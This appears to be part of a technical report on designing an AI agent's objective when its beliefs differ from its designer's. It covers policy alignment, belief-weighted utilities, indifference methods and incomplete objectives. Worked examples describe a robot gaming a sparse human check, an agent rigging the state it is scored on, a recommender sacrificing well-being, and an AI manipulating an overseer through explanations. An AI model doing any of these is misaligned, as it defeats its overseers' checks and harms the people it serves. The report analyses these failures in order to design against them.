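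Much work on AI alignment aims to have an AI learn what a person values and then pursue it. Demski (2018) argues in *Policy Alignment* that even an AI that knew a person's true utility function could be misaligned with her if it maximised that function by its own beliefs. He proposes that the AI should instead do what she, judging by her own beliefs, would want an AI with its evidence to do. In this report's terms, the AI he criticises has a faithful copy of the designer's utility function, and the one he proposes would earn the first-best value.

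Demski's clearest example involves an AI and humans with very different priors. Given all the evidence so far, the AI's plan looks excellent by its own beliefs and terrible by human beliefs, and there is no time to test who is right. An AI that has learned human values carries out the plan because it expects humans to be pleased with the results, while an AI built for policy alignment does not, because humans wouldn't want it to. Demski concedes that one might ask how this situation arose, since an AI that understood human values might have set up safeguards much earlier, knowing that people like to be involved in large decisions about their future.

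Demski responds to the worry that human beliefs are poor by arguing that the relevant beliefs include how a person would respond to evidence she hasn't seen and whose judgement she would rely on. If she trusts a machine-learning algorithm's output more than her own opinion, the AI may run the algorithm and act on the result. The AI also needs its own beliefs, at least to estimate hers, and it can get that estimate wrong. Demski thinks this is a lesser danger, because an AI that knew humans would object to a plan would not go ahead with it.

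Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected in the comments with the example of an AI that knows the winning lottery numbers but cannot explain how. He argued that it should surely buy the ticket, even though its owner, unaware that it knows, would prefer it not to. Shah agreed that in practice we probably want AIs that do what we prefer, because learning a utility function is hard and mistakes could be catastrophic. He saw nothing wrong with maximising the right utility function.

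Demski replied that it depends on whether the owner trusts the AI's beliefs about lotteries. If she thinks they are reliable, she will favour a policy of buying tickets in such cases, and the AI will buy. If she has good reason to think they are unreliable, she has no reason to want the AI to buy, and it would make little sense to build one that did.

The stakes in the two examples are very different, which helps to explain why each side finds its own example so convincing. If a £2 ticket can win £1 million, buying it is worthwhile as long as the owner thinks there is at least a 1 in 500,000 chance that the AI knows the numbers. An AI that followed her beliefs would buy the ticket unless she was almost certain that it was deluded. With the disputed plan, a mistake could be ruinous, so she would need to be very confident in the AI before she wanted it to proceed.

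That still leaves the case where the AI really does know something and its owner has good reason to doubt it. Shah said he would consider the job done if we could magically give an AI the true utility function and a prior that matched the actual universe, even if nobody could justify the prior to humans. Demski thinks such a prior gives humans no reason to trust the AI, and that they might reasonably conclude it was overconfident and want to shut it down. Both positions are coherent, but only Demski's helps a designer who must choose an objective in advance. Someone who knew the truth could judge her choice afterwards by Shah's standard, but when she makes it she has only her own beliefs, P, to go on.

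Shah also wondered how an AI tied to human beliefs could outperform humans, since he would normally expect its advantage to come from better probabilities. Demski answered that the AI could use its computing power to search through far more plans than a person could, judging each one as that person would. Shah still worried that if the AI may explain its plan until the human approves, it is aligned to something it can manipulate. The café owner would face a mild form of this problem if her better-informed agent chose which till records to show her.

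### What the probabilities are

Wei Dai, who suggested the name "policy alignment", thought the debate had overlooked the main question, which is what probabilities are. If they are objective, measuring something like how real each possible world is, he would want an AI to use its greater intellect to find the correct prior and act on it. If they instead express how much a person cares about each possible world, then perhaps the AI should learn that person's probabilities and use them. Dai said he was too confused about his own prior to want an AI to adopt it uncritically.

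Demski argued that a person who knows she is confused also expects certain philosophical arguments to change her mind. Under policy alignment, the AI judges policies by her beliefs, so it would take account of this and might put much effort into looking for those arguments. But he accepted policy alignment only as far as he accepted updateless decision theory, which chooses whole policies from the standpoint of one fixed prior, and he did not accept it entirely. He was not sure that anyone's present beliefs deserve to be locked in for good. Another reason he gave for tying the AI to human beliefs is that we cannot separate a person's probabilities from her utilities by looking only at her choices.

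Dai's question is more pressing for a disputed plan with no precedent than for the bread order. The owner and her agent disagree about how often the café is busy, and counting customers for a few months would bring their estimates together, whatever probabilities are. With the unprecedented plan, no amount of evidence would settle the disagreement in time.

### Asking when the two standards disagree

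Another commenter said that, if forced to choose, he would compromise by having the AI maximise human utility according to its own beliefs, but ask for clarification whenever this led it too far from what the human would approve. He expected policy alignment to have counterexamples too. Demski agreed, but thought they would be harder to find than counterexamples to value learning. He added that if a person has coherent beliefs and utilities, one can prove that a policy-aligned agent does what she would want.

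In the act-or-pass problem, the compromise works well. After a good signal the two standards agree, so the agent acts. After a bad signal the agent wants to act but the designer would want it to pass, so it asks her. She expects it to ask about half the time, but it expects to ask only 26% of the time, so they also disagree about how much of her attention the arrangement will take.

The agent must know the designer's beliefs fairly well to notice that they conflict with its own. If it knew them perfectly, and she had nothing to learn from the conversation, it could predict her answer without asking. Asking helps when the agent can tell her why it disagrees, or when it has misjudged her. For example, if the agent that had read the till records explained its disagreement, the owner could ask to see them. Asking doesn't help in Demski's case, where he stipulates that there is no time to resolve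 the disagreement.

### Telling the agent something other than the truth

A designer can correct for the agent's beliefs without changing them by misstating her utility function. This idea came up in an online discussion of a scheme in which a human evaluator rewards an agent that is trying to learn her utility function. One participant observed that the agent would follow the policy that was optimal under its own prior, which would generally differ from the policy that was optimal under hers. A rational evaluator would therefore depart from the scheme's prescribed rewards and give whatever rewards led the agent to the policy she thought best. This gives her an incentive to deceive the agent about her beliefs or her utility function.

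The reply accepted that the incentive exists. It also doubted that, in general, the two sides could each have a strategy that was best given the other's. But it did not treat this as a serious problem, and advised a human evaluator to report her utility honestly rather than assume that she knows something the AI doesn't.

The act-or-pass problem illustrates that advice numerically. Suppose the designer reports her loss in the bad state as 3 instead of 2. The agent now acts only if its probability of the good state is above 0.75, so it acts after a good signal, when that probability is 0.973, and passes after a bad one, when it is 0.692. If the designer's prior is right, the misstatement turns her expected loss of 0.5 per decision into an expected gain of 0.2. If the agent's prior is right, it reduces her expected gain only from 0.70 to 0.68. Reporting the true loss would be better for her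 only if she were more than 97% sure that the agent's prior was the better one.

These figures depend on the payoffs, and in another problem giving the agent a faithful copy of the designer's own objective might be clearly better. But they show that she needs more reason to do so than the possibility that the agent may know something she doesn't. She also has to compare what she would lose by ignoring its knowledge with what she would lose by letting it act on its mistaken beliefs.

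Deception works less well on an agent that tries to infer what the designer wants. The agent could guess that she exaggerates and discount her reports, and she might then exaggerate more. A designer who installs v avoids this escalation, because the agent pursues v itself, regardless of what she would have written if their beliefs had matched.

### Several principals with different beliefs

When several people share an agent, their beliefs may differ. A policy is Pareto-optimal for them if no other policy would be better for one person without being worse for somebody else. The economist John Harsanyi proved that if everyone has the same beliefs, an agent with such a policy maximises a weighted sum of their utilities, with fixed weights. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) shows that this is no longer true when beliefs differ.

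In one example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each gets a utility of 30 from the whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Alice is 90% sure that it will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. If the robot splits the cake, each gets 20. If it instead gives the whole cake to Alice when the cake is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27.

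No robot with fixed weights will follow the second policy. If the robot puts weight r on Alice's utility and 1 − r on Bob's, giving Alice the whole cake scores 30r, giving it to Bob scores 30(1 − r), and splitting it scores 20. The robot splits the cake if r is between one third and two thirds. Outside that range, it gives the whole cake to the same person whatever the colour. Critch and Russell also check the two borderline values and find that somebody is always worse off than under the bet.

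They prove that a Pareto-optimal agent must judge Alice's prospects by Alice's beliefs and Bob's by Bob's, and that at each step it must multiply each person's original weight by the probability that person's beliefs gave to everything the agent has observed so far. If the weights start out equal and the cake is red, they shift to 0.9 for Alice and 0.1 for Bob. Giving Alice the whole cake then scores 27, compared with 20 for splitting it. If Alice and Bob share the same beliefs, they give the same probability to whatever the agent observes, so their relative weights stay fixed and Harsanyi's formula applies. With only one principal, the agent maximises her utility by her own beliefs. This is policy alignment, an idea that Demski says came out of a conversation with Critch.

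Bob could quickly lose most of his control over the agent. If two observations each favoured Alice's beliefs by 9 to 1, his share of the weight would fall from a half to about 1%. Critch and Russell acknowledge that the principals must remain willing to honour the arrangement after the agent has settled their bets, and Bob might well regret having signed. They still hope that such terms could make jointly owning a powerful AI more attractive to rival nations than racing to build separate ones.

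Alice and Bob each expect 27 from the bet, but it yields a total of 30 whatever the true chance of a red cake, while the split yields a total of 40. An onlooker who cared equally about both would tell the robot to split the cake. The bet looks better only because Alice and Bob each judge their payoff by their own beliefs, and at least one of them is mistaken.

Critch and Russell therefore call it critical that the principals know each other's beliefs and that neither wants to revise their own any further. If Bob is sure that the cake is green because he has spoken to the baker, Alice should find that out before she agrees to the bet.

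## Can a different utility function cancel the difference in beliefs?

Suppose the designer has considered deferring to the agent and has decided to stand by her own beliefs. If the two of them agree about how the signal depends on the state and differ only in their priors, she can cancel the difference completely. She multiplies each of her utilities by the ratio of her prior to the agent's:

v(a, state) = u(a, state) × P(state) / Q(state)

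This is the belief-weighted utility, which raises the stakes in states that the agent considers less likely than the designer does and lowers them in states that the agent considers more likely.

### The derivation

Write P(s | state) for the probability of signal s in a given state, which both parties agree on. By Bayes' rule, the agent's expected utility from action a after signal s is

E_Q[v(a, state) | s] = Σ Q(state) × P(s | state) × v(a, state) / Q(s)

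where the sum runs over the states. Substituting the belief-weighted utility for v cancels Q(state) and leaves

Σ P(state) × P(s | state) × u(a, state) / Q(s) = [P(s) / Q(s)] × E_P[u(a, state) | s]

The factor P(s)/Q(s) is positive and the same for every action, so it doesn't affect how the agent ranks them. After every signal, the agent ranks the actions exactly as the designer would, and W(v) equals the first-best value. Ties don't harm her, for the same reason as when she gives a faithful copy to an agent that shares her beliefs.

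### The act-or-pass agent

In the act-or-pass example, the designer's prior for the good state was 0.5 and the agent's was 0.9. The weights are 0.5/0.9 = 5/9 in the good state and 0.5/0.1 = 5 in the bad one, so the gain of 1 becomes 5/9 and the loss of 2 becomes 10. Only relative sizes matter, so we can multiply both by 9/5 to get a gain of 1 and a loss of 18. Comparing odds gives the same result more quickly. The agent's odds on the good state are 9 to 1 and the designer's are even, so if the gain stays at 1, the loss must be multiplied by nine.

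The agent's odds are 36 to 1 after a good signal, which is enough to risk a loss of 18, but only 2.25 to 1 after a bad signal, which is not enough. The agent therefore acts only after a good signal, and the designer's expected payoff is the full 0.2 instead of the −0.5 from a faithful copy.

Any loss between 2.25 and 36 would have done as well, because the signal has only two values and the agent only has to respond differently to each. Suppose instead that the signal can be of any strength. The designer wants the agent to act when the evidence favours the good state by more than 2 to 1. An agent that starts with odds of 9 to 1 and faces a loss of 3 acts even when the evidence favours the bad state, provided it does so by less than 3 to 1. With a loss of 30, the agent acts only when the evidence favours the good state by more than 10 to 3, so it passes up some offers the designer would want.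 Only a loss of 18 puts the agent's cut-off at 2 to 1, however finely the signal is graded.

### Choices reveal only the product

The new objective doesn't change the agent's beliefs. After a bad signal, the agent still assigns the good state a probability of 69%, and it would report that figure if asked. It passes because expected utility is a sum of terms, each a probability times a utility. If one factor doubles and the other halves, the term stays the same, and so do the agent's choices.

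*Policy Alignment* illustrates this with an agent that maximises love and seems to ignore all evidence that love isn't real. Nobody could tell from its behaviour whether it thinks a universe without love is extremely improbable or doesn't care what happens in one.

Economists know the problem from insurance. Someone who buys a lot of health insurance may expect to fall ill, or may have more use for money when ill. The second explanation is an example of state-dependent utility, where the same outcome is worth different amounts in different states. Leonard Savage's standard theory of choice can recover a person's probabilities from her choices because it rules out state-dependent utility. Karni and Schmeidler, in *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities*, work within Savage's framework but let utility depend on events. The probabilities are then no longer unique, so they have to give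 a separate economic argument for treating one set as the person's own.

This ambiguity is useful to the designer, provided that v can depend on the state. A commenter on Armstrong's forum post *Utility vs Probability* considered a utility function that can score only outcomes. With two actions, the agent's behaviour depends on one number for each possible world, which is the world's prior probability times the difference in expected utility between the actions there. A new utility function can offset any change in the prior only if it can set all these numbers independently. The algebra requires more outcomes than worlds for this, although the commenter expected it to be possible in most practical cases because there would be more worlds than outcomes. With only two outcomes, say "sold out" and "bread left over", an objective can only rank them, so it has nothing to adjust. Act-or-pass avoids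 this problem because a gain occurs only in the good state and a loss only in the bad one.

### The Jeffrey-Bolker theory

Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker developed a theory of choice in which beliefs and values are even harder to separate. *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism* (Broome, 1990) explains it to economists. Savage attaches probabilities to states and utilities to outcomes, whereas Jeffrey attaches both to propositions, such as "I have a refreshing swim with friends". That proposition divides into swimming with cramp and swimming without, and its utility is the average of their utilities, weighted by their probabilities. Swimming with cramp divides in turn into drowning and surviving. In Bolker's version the division never ends, so every utility depends partly on beliefs.

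Broome notes that in this theory, a person's preferences determine their utility function only up to a "fractional linear" transformation, which replaces U with (aU + b)/(cU + d). This can change more than the function's scale and zero point. When c isn't zero, the probabilities have to change too for the new utilities to represent the same preferences.

Demski's *Probability is real and value is complex* presents this geometrically, building on an observation by Nesov in *Bayesian utility* and a construction by Scott Garrabrant. It represents each event as an arrow with two coordinates, the event's probability and that probability times the event's utility. When two events can't both happen, the arrow for "one or the other" is the sum of their arrows. Rotating all the arrows by the same angle changes every probability and utility but not the order of preference, as long as no probability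 becomes negative.

In Demski's example, a traveller must go left or right and doesn't know which of two equally likely worlds she is in. The left path is better in Left World and the right path is better in Right World. Rotating by 30 degrees and rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1 gives the following figures.

| World and path | Probability | Utility | Probability after rotation | Utility after rotation |
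|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left World, left path | 0.25 | 1 | 0.11 | 3.73 |
| Left World, right path | 0.25 | −1 | 0.39 | −0.27 |
| Right World, left path | 0.25 | −0.5 | 0.32 | 0.06 |
| Right World, right path | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.18 | 1.51 |

Before the rotation, going left is worth 0.25 and going right −0.25. Afterwards they are worth 0.97 and 0.29, so she still goes left. But going left is now evidence that she is in Right World. One commenter asked how a choice could be correlated with a hidden fact, and suspected the picture was a poor fit for decision-making. Demski agreed that the correlation was weird but said it followed from the axioms. The designer's weights don't create this correlation, because they depend only on the state.

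According to a comment on *Subjective naturalism in decision theory*, the probabilities become unique again if utilities are unbounded or if the theory includes direct judgements about which of two events is more probable. An agent that reports its forecasts supplies such judgements.

### Making an agent disregard an event

AI safety researchers arrived at the same device while looking for a way to make an agent behave as if some event would never happen, without giving it a false belief. Armstrong's post states the general rule that, if the agent can't influence an event X, doubling all the utilities in the worlds where X happens has the same effect on the agent's choices as doubling its odds on X. Multiplying those utilities by zero makes the agent act as if X were impossible.

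Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) call this "effective disbelief" in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*. They prove that replacing an agent's reward R with a constant whenever the event happens makes the agent behave as though it were certain the event would not happen. In the belief-weighted utility, this corresponds to a P that gives the event zero probability and otherwise agrees with Q.

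In their example, a robot at a concert venue is meant to give wristbands to people who are old enough to drink, and later serves at the bar. Half of the attendees are adults, and appearance correctly indicates whether someone is an adult two times in three. The robot gains a point for serving someone with a wristband and loses one for serving someone without. It also loses a point for asking for identification. A human checks 1% of the attendees and corrects any mistakes, and the robot loses a point for each correction. The robot's best plan is to give everyone a wristband, which earns it 0.99 points per person, compared with about 0.50 for giving them only to people who look like adults.

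Armstrong and O'Rourke's remedy is to hold the reward constant whenever the human doesn't check. The robot knows that checks are rare, but its decisions now affect its reward only when a check happens. If it gives a wristband to someone who looks too young and a check follows, it has a one in three chance of gaining a point and a two in three chance of losing one, an average of −1/3. It refuses, because refusing is worth 0. For someone who looks like an adult, giving a wristband is worth +1/3 on average, so the robot hands it over.

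Nobody at the venue believes that the human checks everyone. Here P stands for the beliefs the designers want the robot to act on, whether or not they hold those beliefs themselves.

Commenters on *Utility vs Probability* asked whether changing the agent's utility differs at all from giving it a false belief. Armstrong had called false beliefs dangerous, partly because they might not be stable. When a critic asked for one case in which the two methods led to different behaviour, Armstrong admitted that his real reason for preferring to change the utility was that it felt safer, since every suggestion he had heard for giving an AI false beliefs seemed to fail. He later added that changing one probability requires adjusting many related ones to match, whereas a change in utility is automatically consistent. The critic replied that the ordinary way to make X more likely, raising the probability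 of every world containing X by the same factor, is also consistent and has the same effect as Armstrong's method.

The critic seems right about choices when the factor is above zero. Another participant suggested that the two agents differ when the factor is zero and the event happens anyway. The agent with the false belief is then in a world it considers impossible, while the agent with the altered utility is in a world where its actions can't change its utility. The second situation is easier to reason about, since Bayes' rule doesn't define how to update on an event with probability zero.

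### If the agent can influence the state

All of this assumes that the agent can't affect which state occurs. Armstrong and O'Rourke call such an event "unriggable", meaning that its probability is the same whatever policy the agent follows. The café shows why this matters. The owner's prior for a busy day was 40% and the agent's was 90%, so the weights are 4/9 for busy days and 6 for quiet ones. Scaled to leave the busy-day figures unchanged, the belief-weighted utility is

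| | Busy day | Quiet day |
|---|---|---|
| Large order | 200 | 0 |
| Small order | 120 | 1,080 |

With these scores, the agent orders large after a sunny forecast and small after a rainy one, which earns the owner the first-best £112. But the highest score in the table now goes to a quiet day with a small order, so if the agent could also put a "closed" sign on the door, it would do so to keep customers away.

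The owner can remove this incentive by subtracting 1,000 from both scores for a quiet day. The agent still places the same orders, because the gap between the two scores hasn't changed. A quiet day with a small order now scores 80, its true value. But a quiet day with a large order scores −1,000, so an agent that has placed a large order gains 1,200 if the day turns out busy, while the owner gains only £200. The agent would therefore spend far too much on last-minute advertising. No other constant solves the problem, because the benefit of a busy day should be £160 greater with a large order than with a small one, and in the weighted table it is 1,160 greater whatever constant is subtracted.

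Armstrong's post considers the more modest aim of choosing the constant so that the agent has no preference about whether the event happens. This requires access to the agent's own probabilities, and the agent's indifference can end when it gets new information. For example, an agent that is indifferent about the result of a coin toss may start to care when it learns that someone it dislikes has bet on heads.

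### States that the agent rules out

As the agent becomes more certain of the good state, the loss the designer must write into the objective for the bad state grows without limit. It is 198 for a prior of 0.99 and 19,998 for a prior of 0.9999. If the agent is completely certain, no loss is large enough, because the agent multiplies it by zero. The signal can't change the agent's belief either, since no evidence can raise a probability of zero, so the agent either always acts or always passes. The designer can then do no better than an objective that makes it always pass, which is worth 0.

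The opposite case, in which the designer rules out a state that the agent considers possible, is harmless because the state gets zero weight and the agent disregards it. But no weight can make the agent take account of a state that it has ruled out itself. This matters most when the agent's model omits a state altogether, because the designer may have no sign of the omission until she sees what the agent does.

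### Weights based on the wrong prior

The designer also has to know the agent's prior. The designer can halve the agent's odds on an event without knowing what they are, but has to know them to bring them to a particular figure. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that the agent's model of the world is the true one, and note that their methods must use the agent's model where the two differ.

In act-or-pass with the two-valued signal, writing a loss of 18 into the agent's utility function gives the designer the full 0.2 if the agent's prior for the good state is between about 0.818 and 0.986. A faithful copy of her own utility function does so for priors between about 0.333 and 0.889. If she writes 18 and the agent's prior is 0.7, the agent never acts, and she loses the 0.2 that the faithful copy would have given her. If its prior is 0.99, it acts every time and she expects −0.5, as with the faithful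 copy. A designer who is unsure of Q therefore can't assume that correcting the objective is safer than copying her own.

The designer has an advantage over an economist studying people, who can observe only products of probability and utility. She wrote v, so she can divide it out. If she offers the agent the bet before any signal arrives and raises the loss step by step, the agent stops acting when the loss passes 9, which reveals its odds. This works only if the agent maximises v. If training has left it with some other objective, she can't separate its probabilities from its utilities either.

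### Disagreement about the signal

The derivation also assumed that the two parties agree about how the signal depends on the state. If they disagree, the weight that would correct the agent is P(state, s)/Q(state, s), the ratio of the joint probabilities. This ratio usually varies with the signal, but v depends only on the action and the state.

A different utility function can still correct for some disagreements of this kind. Dorst and colleagues' agent that gave the true state a probability of only 20% always took the losing bet, but it always takes the winning one if the designer reverses its scores. At the other extreme, the café agent that ignored the forecast places the same order every day under any objective that gives it a definite preference.

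Sometimes no utility function can correct for an agent's different beliefs, even when the agent responds strongly to the signal. One example is a version of the act-or-pass problem in which both parties start with even priors and the signal has three values.

| | First signal | Second signal | Third signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designer: probability in the good state | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Designer: probability in the bad state | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
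| Agent: probability in the good state | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Agent: probability in the bad state | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Designer's posterior for the good state | 0.33 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Agent's posterior for the good state | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Contribution to the designer's value if the agent acts | −0.45 | +0.1 | −0.15 |

The designer wants the agent to act only after the second signal, a policy that would be worth 0.1. Because the priors are equal, the belief-weighted utility is the same as the faithful copy. An agent with this utility acts only after the third signal, which the designer expects to be worth −0.15.

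No other objective makes the agent follow the plan she wants. Whatever v is, the agent's expected gain from acting is the average of its gains in the two states, weighted by their probabilities, so it is linear in the agent's posterior. The posterior after the second signal, 0.5, is halfway between the other two, so the expected gain after that signal is the average of the expected gains after the first and third. If the agent strictly prefers to act after the second signal, this average is positive, so at least one of the other two gains is also positive and the agent will act after that signal too.

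The one way around this is an objective that makes the agent indifferent after all three signals, so that acting after the second alone is among its best responses. But acting after the first and third is a best response too, and W(v) counts the worst one, which gives −0.6. Among objectives without ties, the agent can be made to follow any of six plans:

| Signals after which the agent acts | Designer's value |
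|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Second and third | −0.05 |
| Third | −0.15 |
| First and second | −0.35 |
| First | −0.45 |
| All three | −0.5 |

The best she can do is have the agent never act, which is no better than deploying no agent. If v could also depend on the signal, she could reward acting after the second one. But then she would need to list the signals in advance and decide what to do about each, which is much of the work she wanted the agent for.

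### Choosing the agent's beliefs instead

If the designer could choose the agent's beliefs, she would give it her own reading of the three signals and a faithful copy of her utility function, and she would get the 0.1.

Espitia calls the choice of an agent's beliefs "belief design" and studies it where the employee's preferences differ from the organisation's. In one of Espitia's examples, the organisation's ideal action is 0 or 10 with equal probability, and the employee sees a signal that is right 80% of the time. The employee is reluctant to go to extremes, so he would choose 3 when the organisation's ideal is 0 and about 6.3 when it is 10. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the action and its own ideal.

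| Who decides | Actions after the two signals | Organisation's expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| The organisation, without the signal | 5 and 5 | 25 |
| An employee who reads the signal correctly | 3.7 and 5.7 | 20.1 |
| An employee who thinks the signal is always right | 3 and 6.3 | 17.9 |
| The organisation, if it could see the signal | 2 and 8 | 16 |

The organisation does better with the employee who trusts the signal too much, because his overconfidence partly offsets his reluctance. More generally, Espitia shows that the organisation wants the employee's actions to differ from its own preferred ones by the same expected amount after every signal. An employee who reads the signal correctly is the best choice if and only if the expected difference between their preferred actions doesn't vary with the signal. If the agent has a faithful copy of the designer's utility function, there is no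 difference, so the designer would want the agent to read the signal as she does.

Beliefs can't make up for every fault in a utility function, though. The commenter who worked out when utilities can replace beliefs also considered the reverse. An agent that scores acting above passing in both states will act whatever it believes, so a designer would have to change its objective. In Espitia's example, too, choosing the employee's utility function freely would reduce the loss to 16.

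The two methods correct different disagreements. Espitia's employee always shares the organisation's base rates, so the candidates would not include an agent that assigns a prior of 0.9 to a state when the designer considers the states equally likely. The belief-weighted utility corrects this disagreement about base rates, but fails when the designer and agent disagree about how signals relate to states.

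Espitia interprets belief design mainly as hiring, where the firm chooses among candidates who already hold their beliefs. He assumes that the pool of candidates is varied enough and that the firm can observe each candidate's beliefs. An AI designer could try something similar by choosing among trained models, or by training one on records of past signals and the states that followed.

Records of the signals alone would not be enough. In the three-signal example, the designer expects the signals to arrive 45%, 25% and 30% of the time, while the agent expects 25%, 50% and 25%, so a count would soon show that at least one of them is wrong. But even if the count matched the designer's figures and the agent accepted them, the agent could keep its even prior and assign the good state probabilities of 30%, 50% and 80% after the three signals. The second posterior is still between the other two,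 so no objective can make the agent act only after the second signal.

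## What is the best choice when only some utility functions are available?

Specifying the belief-weighted utility requires a number for every action in every state, and the designer often can't supply them all. She then has to pick the objective with the highest W(v) from V, the set of available utility functions. Even if V contains her own utility function, another member may serve her better.

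*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) studies this problem with two AI systems, a solver and an auditor that checks the solver's solutions. The designer picks the rewards for both from a fixed class.

Several things can keep an objective out of V. The designer may be able to score only outcomes, as with the café objective that could only rank "sold out" against "bread left over". She may be able to reward only what she can measure, such as the day's takings but not whether the customers enjoyed themselves. She has limited time to write code or label examples, which limits how much information an objective can carry. A company may have to give one objective to an agent that does many different jobs. In the model of Wu and colleagues, the leader can only add to the follower's reward function in certain states and can't replace it.

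### One objective for two tasks

Suppose the act-or-pass agent receives two kinds of offer equally often. The designer thinks the good state has a 0.5 chance for both kinds, while the agent thinks it has a 0.9 chance for one kind and a 0.1 chance for the other. As before, acting gains the designer 1 in the good state and loses her 2 in the bad one, and the signal is right 80% of the time. She can choose the loss she writes into the objective, but she must use the same loss for both kinds of offer.

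The agent acts when its odds on the good state exceed the loss in its objective. For offers with a prior of 0.9, its odds are 36 after a good signal and 2.25 after a bad one. For offers with a prior of 0.1, they are about 0.44 and 0.03.

| Loss in the objective | Offers with prior 0.9 | Offers with prior 0.1 | Designer's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.03 | Always acts | Always acts | −0.5 |
| 0.03 to 0.44 | Always acts | Acts after a good signal | −0.15 |
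| 0.44 to 2.25 | Always acts | Never acts | −0.25 |
| 2.25 to 36 | Acts after a good signal | Never acts | 0.1 |
| Above 36 | Never acts | Never acts | 0 |

The faithful copy of the designer's utility function has a loss of 2 and is worth −0.25. With a single loss for all offers, the best she can do is 0.1, which any loss between 2.25 and 36 achieves. She could reach the first-best value of 0.2 if she could set a separate loss for each kind of offer, such as 18 for the offers the agent likes and 2/9 for the others. A single loss can't achieve this because the agent needs a loss above 2.25 to be careful enough with the offers it likes, but a loss below 0.44 to accept any of the others.

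The designer can't judge how good an objective is by how closely it resembles u. An objective with a loss of 0.4, a fifth of the true figure, does better than u itself. A loss of a million does better still, because it amounts to switching the agent off. Changing the loss from 2.2 to 2.3 changes the objective's value to her by 0.35, but changing it from 3 to 35 makes no difference.

The agent's average prior over the two kinds of offer is 0.5, the same as the designer's. If the designer checked only this average, she might conclude that the agent's beliefs needed no correction.

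The best loss also depends on the mix of tasks. If the agent likes a share q of the offers, a loss between 2.25 and 36 is worth 0.2q, and a loss between 0.03 and 0.44 is worth 0.2 − 0.7q. The lower range is better when q is below 2/9. The true loss of 2 lies between the two ranges and is never the best choice.

### Objectives that leave something out

A limit on V can do harm even if the agent has no mistaken beliefs. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a designer who cares about L attributes of the world but can include only J < L of them in the objective. In the model, more of any attribute is better for her but uses up a shared resource, so once the resource runs out, the agent can raise one attribute only by lowering another. The objective increases with every attribute it includes. The agent changes the world step by step until the objective is as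 high as possible, and the designer knows nothing else about how it will behave.

Their example is a service that recommends content. The designer's utility is the sum of four scores, for advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of the scores can add up to at most 100, which represents users' limited attention. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the objective counts only revenue and engagement. Suppose no score can be negative and the service starts with scores of 1, 1, 7 and 7.

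| | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Agent's score | Designer's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| On the way | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| At the end | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The agent helps the designer at first, because revenue and engagement were too low. It then keeps going after all four scores are equal, which is the best state for her, and leaves her worse off than when it started. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell find that her utility rises and then falls whichever two attributes the objective mentions. They prove that, if the process converges, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If one were any higher, the agent could lower it and use the freed resource to raise an attribute the objective mentions.

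### When the loss has no limit

In the example, the designer can't lose much, because no score can fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem is about attributes that can fall much further. Its central condition is that, for any level of utility, the feasible states that reach this level form a compact set. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction is either impossible or gives a result worse than that level. The theorem states that an agent with any incomplete objective will end up below any given level of utility, however low, if an omitted attribute can fall far enough.

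The proof starts with the states that reach the chosen level. By compactness, one of them scores highest on the agent's objective. But from that state the agent can lower an omitted attribute a little further and use the freed resource to raise one that the objective includes. The new state scores higher, so it can't be among the states that reach the level. The states that score highest overall must therefore fall below the level.

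Without the condition, leaving an attribute out of the agent's objective may do no harm. Suppose the designer values revenue and diversity equally, and giving up one unit of diversity always allows two more units of revenue. An agent that maximises revenue alone then makes her better off without limit. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that diminishing returns rule this out, given some further conditions on the form of the utility function and the constraint. They define an attribute's sensitivity as the utility the designer gains from a little more of it, divided by the extra resource used. If every sensitivity falls towards zero as the attribute increases, the agent's trades eventually reduce her utility.

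Some of the other assumptions are easier to doubt. If each attribute has a fixed minimum, the loss is finite, because the designer's utility can't fall below its value when every attribute is at its minimum. The loss can grow without limit only if these minimums keep getting lower. The model also assumes that all the attributes compete for the same resource, but some of them support one another. For example, a service that drives its users away will not earn advertising revenue for long. An agent that takes this into account has a reason to protect users' well-being even though its objective doesn't mention it.

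The theorem also covers only objectives that keep rising with each attribute they include. A designer could instead stop counting revenue and engagement above 5. The agent would then have no reason to go past the midpoint in the table, but it would also have no reason to protect diversity and well-being. A state with scores of 5, 5, 0 and 0 would maximize its objective. Since W(v) counts the worst of the agent's best responses, this objective is worth 10, less than the uncapped one.

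### Two remedies for an incomplete objective

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first consider an agent that leaves every omitted attribute unchanged. If its objective is u with the omitted attributes held at their starting values, any gain in its score is an equal gain for the designer. However, the agent must hold constant many things that nobody has listed for it. It may also achieve very little. In the recommendation example, keeping diversity and well-being at 7 leaves no room for more revenue or engagement.

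The other remedy is to let the designer revise the objective, or switch the agent off, at regular intervals. If the agent can behave arbitrarily between revisions, it might destroy a great deal of well-being for a tiny gain in revenue, so the best guarantee comes from switching it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the agent is efficient, meaning that it lowers an omitted attribute only to raise one that the objective mentions. If the designer always mentions the J attributes with the highest sensitivities, and the agent changes the world slowly compared with how often she revises the objective, each step makes her better off. The guarantee lasts until the J + 1 most sensitive attributes are equally sensitive. In the example, she would reward revenue and engagement and stop the agent when all the scores reached 5.

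Combining the remedies provably leads to the best possible state. At each step, the objective includes only the most and the least sensitive attributes, and the agent holds the rest constant. For the recommendation service, this takes two steps. The agent first trades well-being for revenue until both are 5, which raises the designer's utility from 16 to 18. It then does the same with diversity and engagement, which raises the designer's utility to 20.

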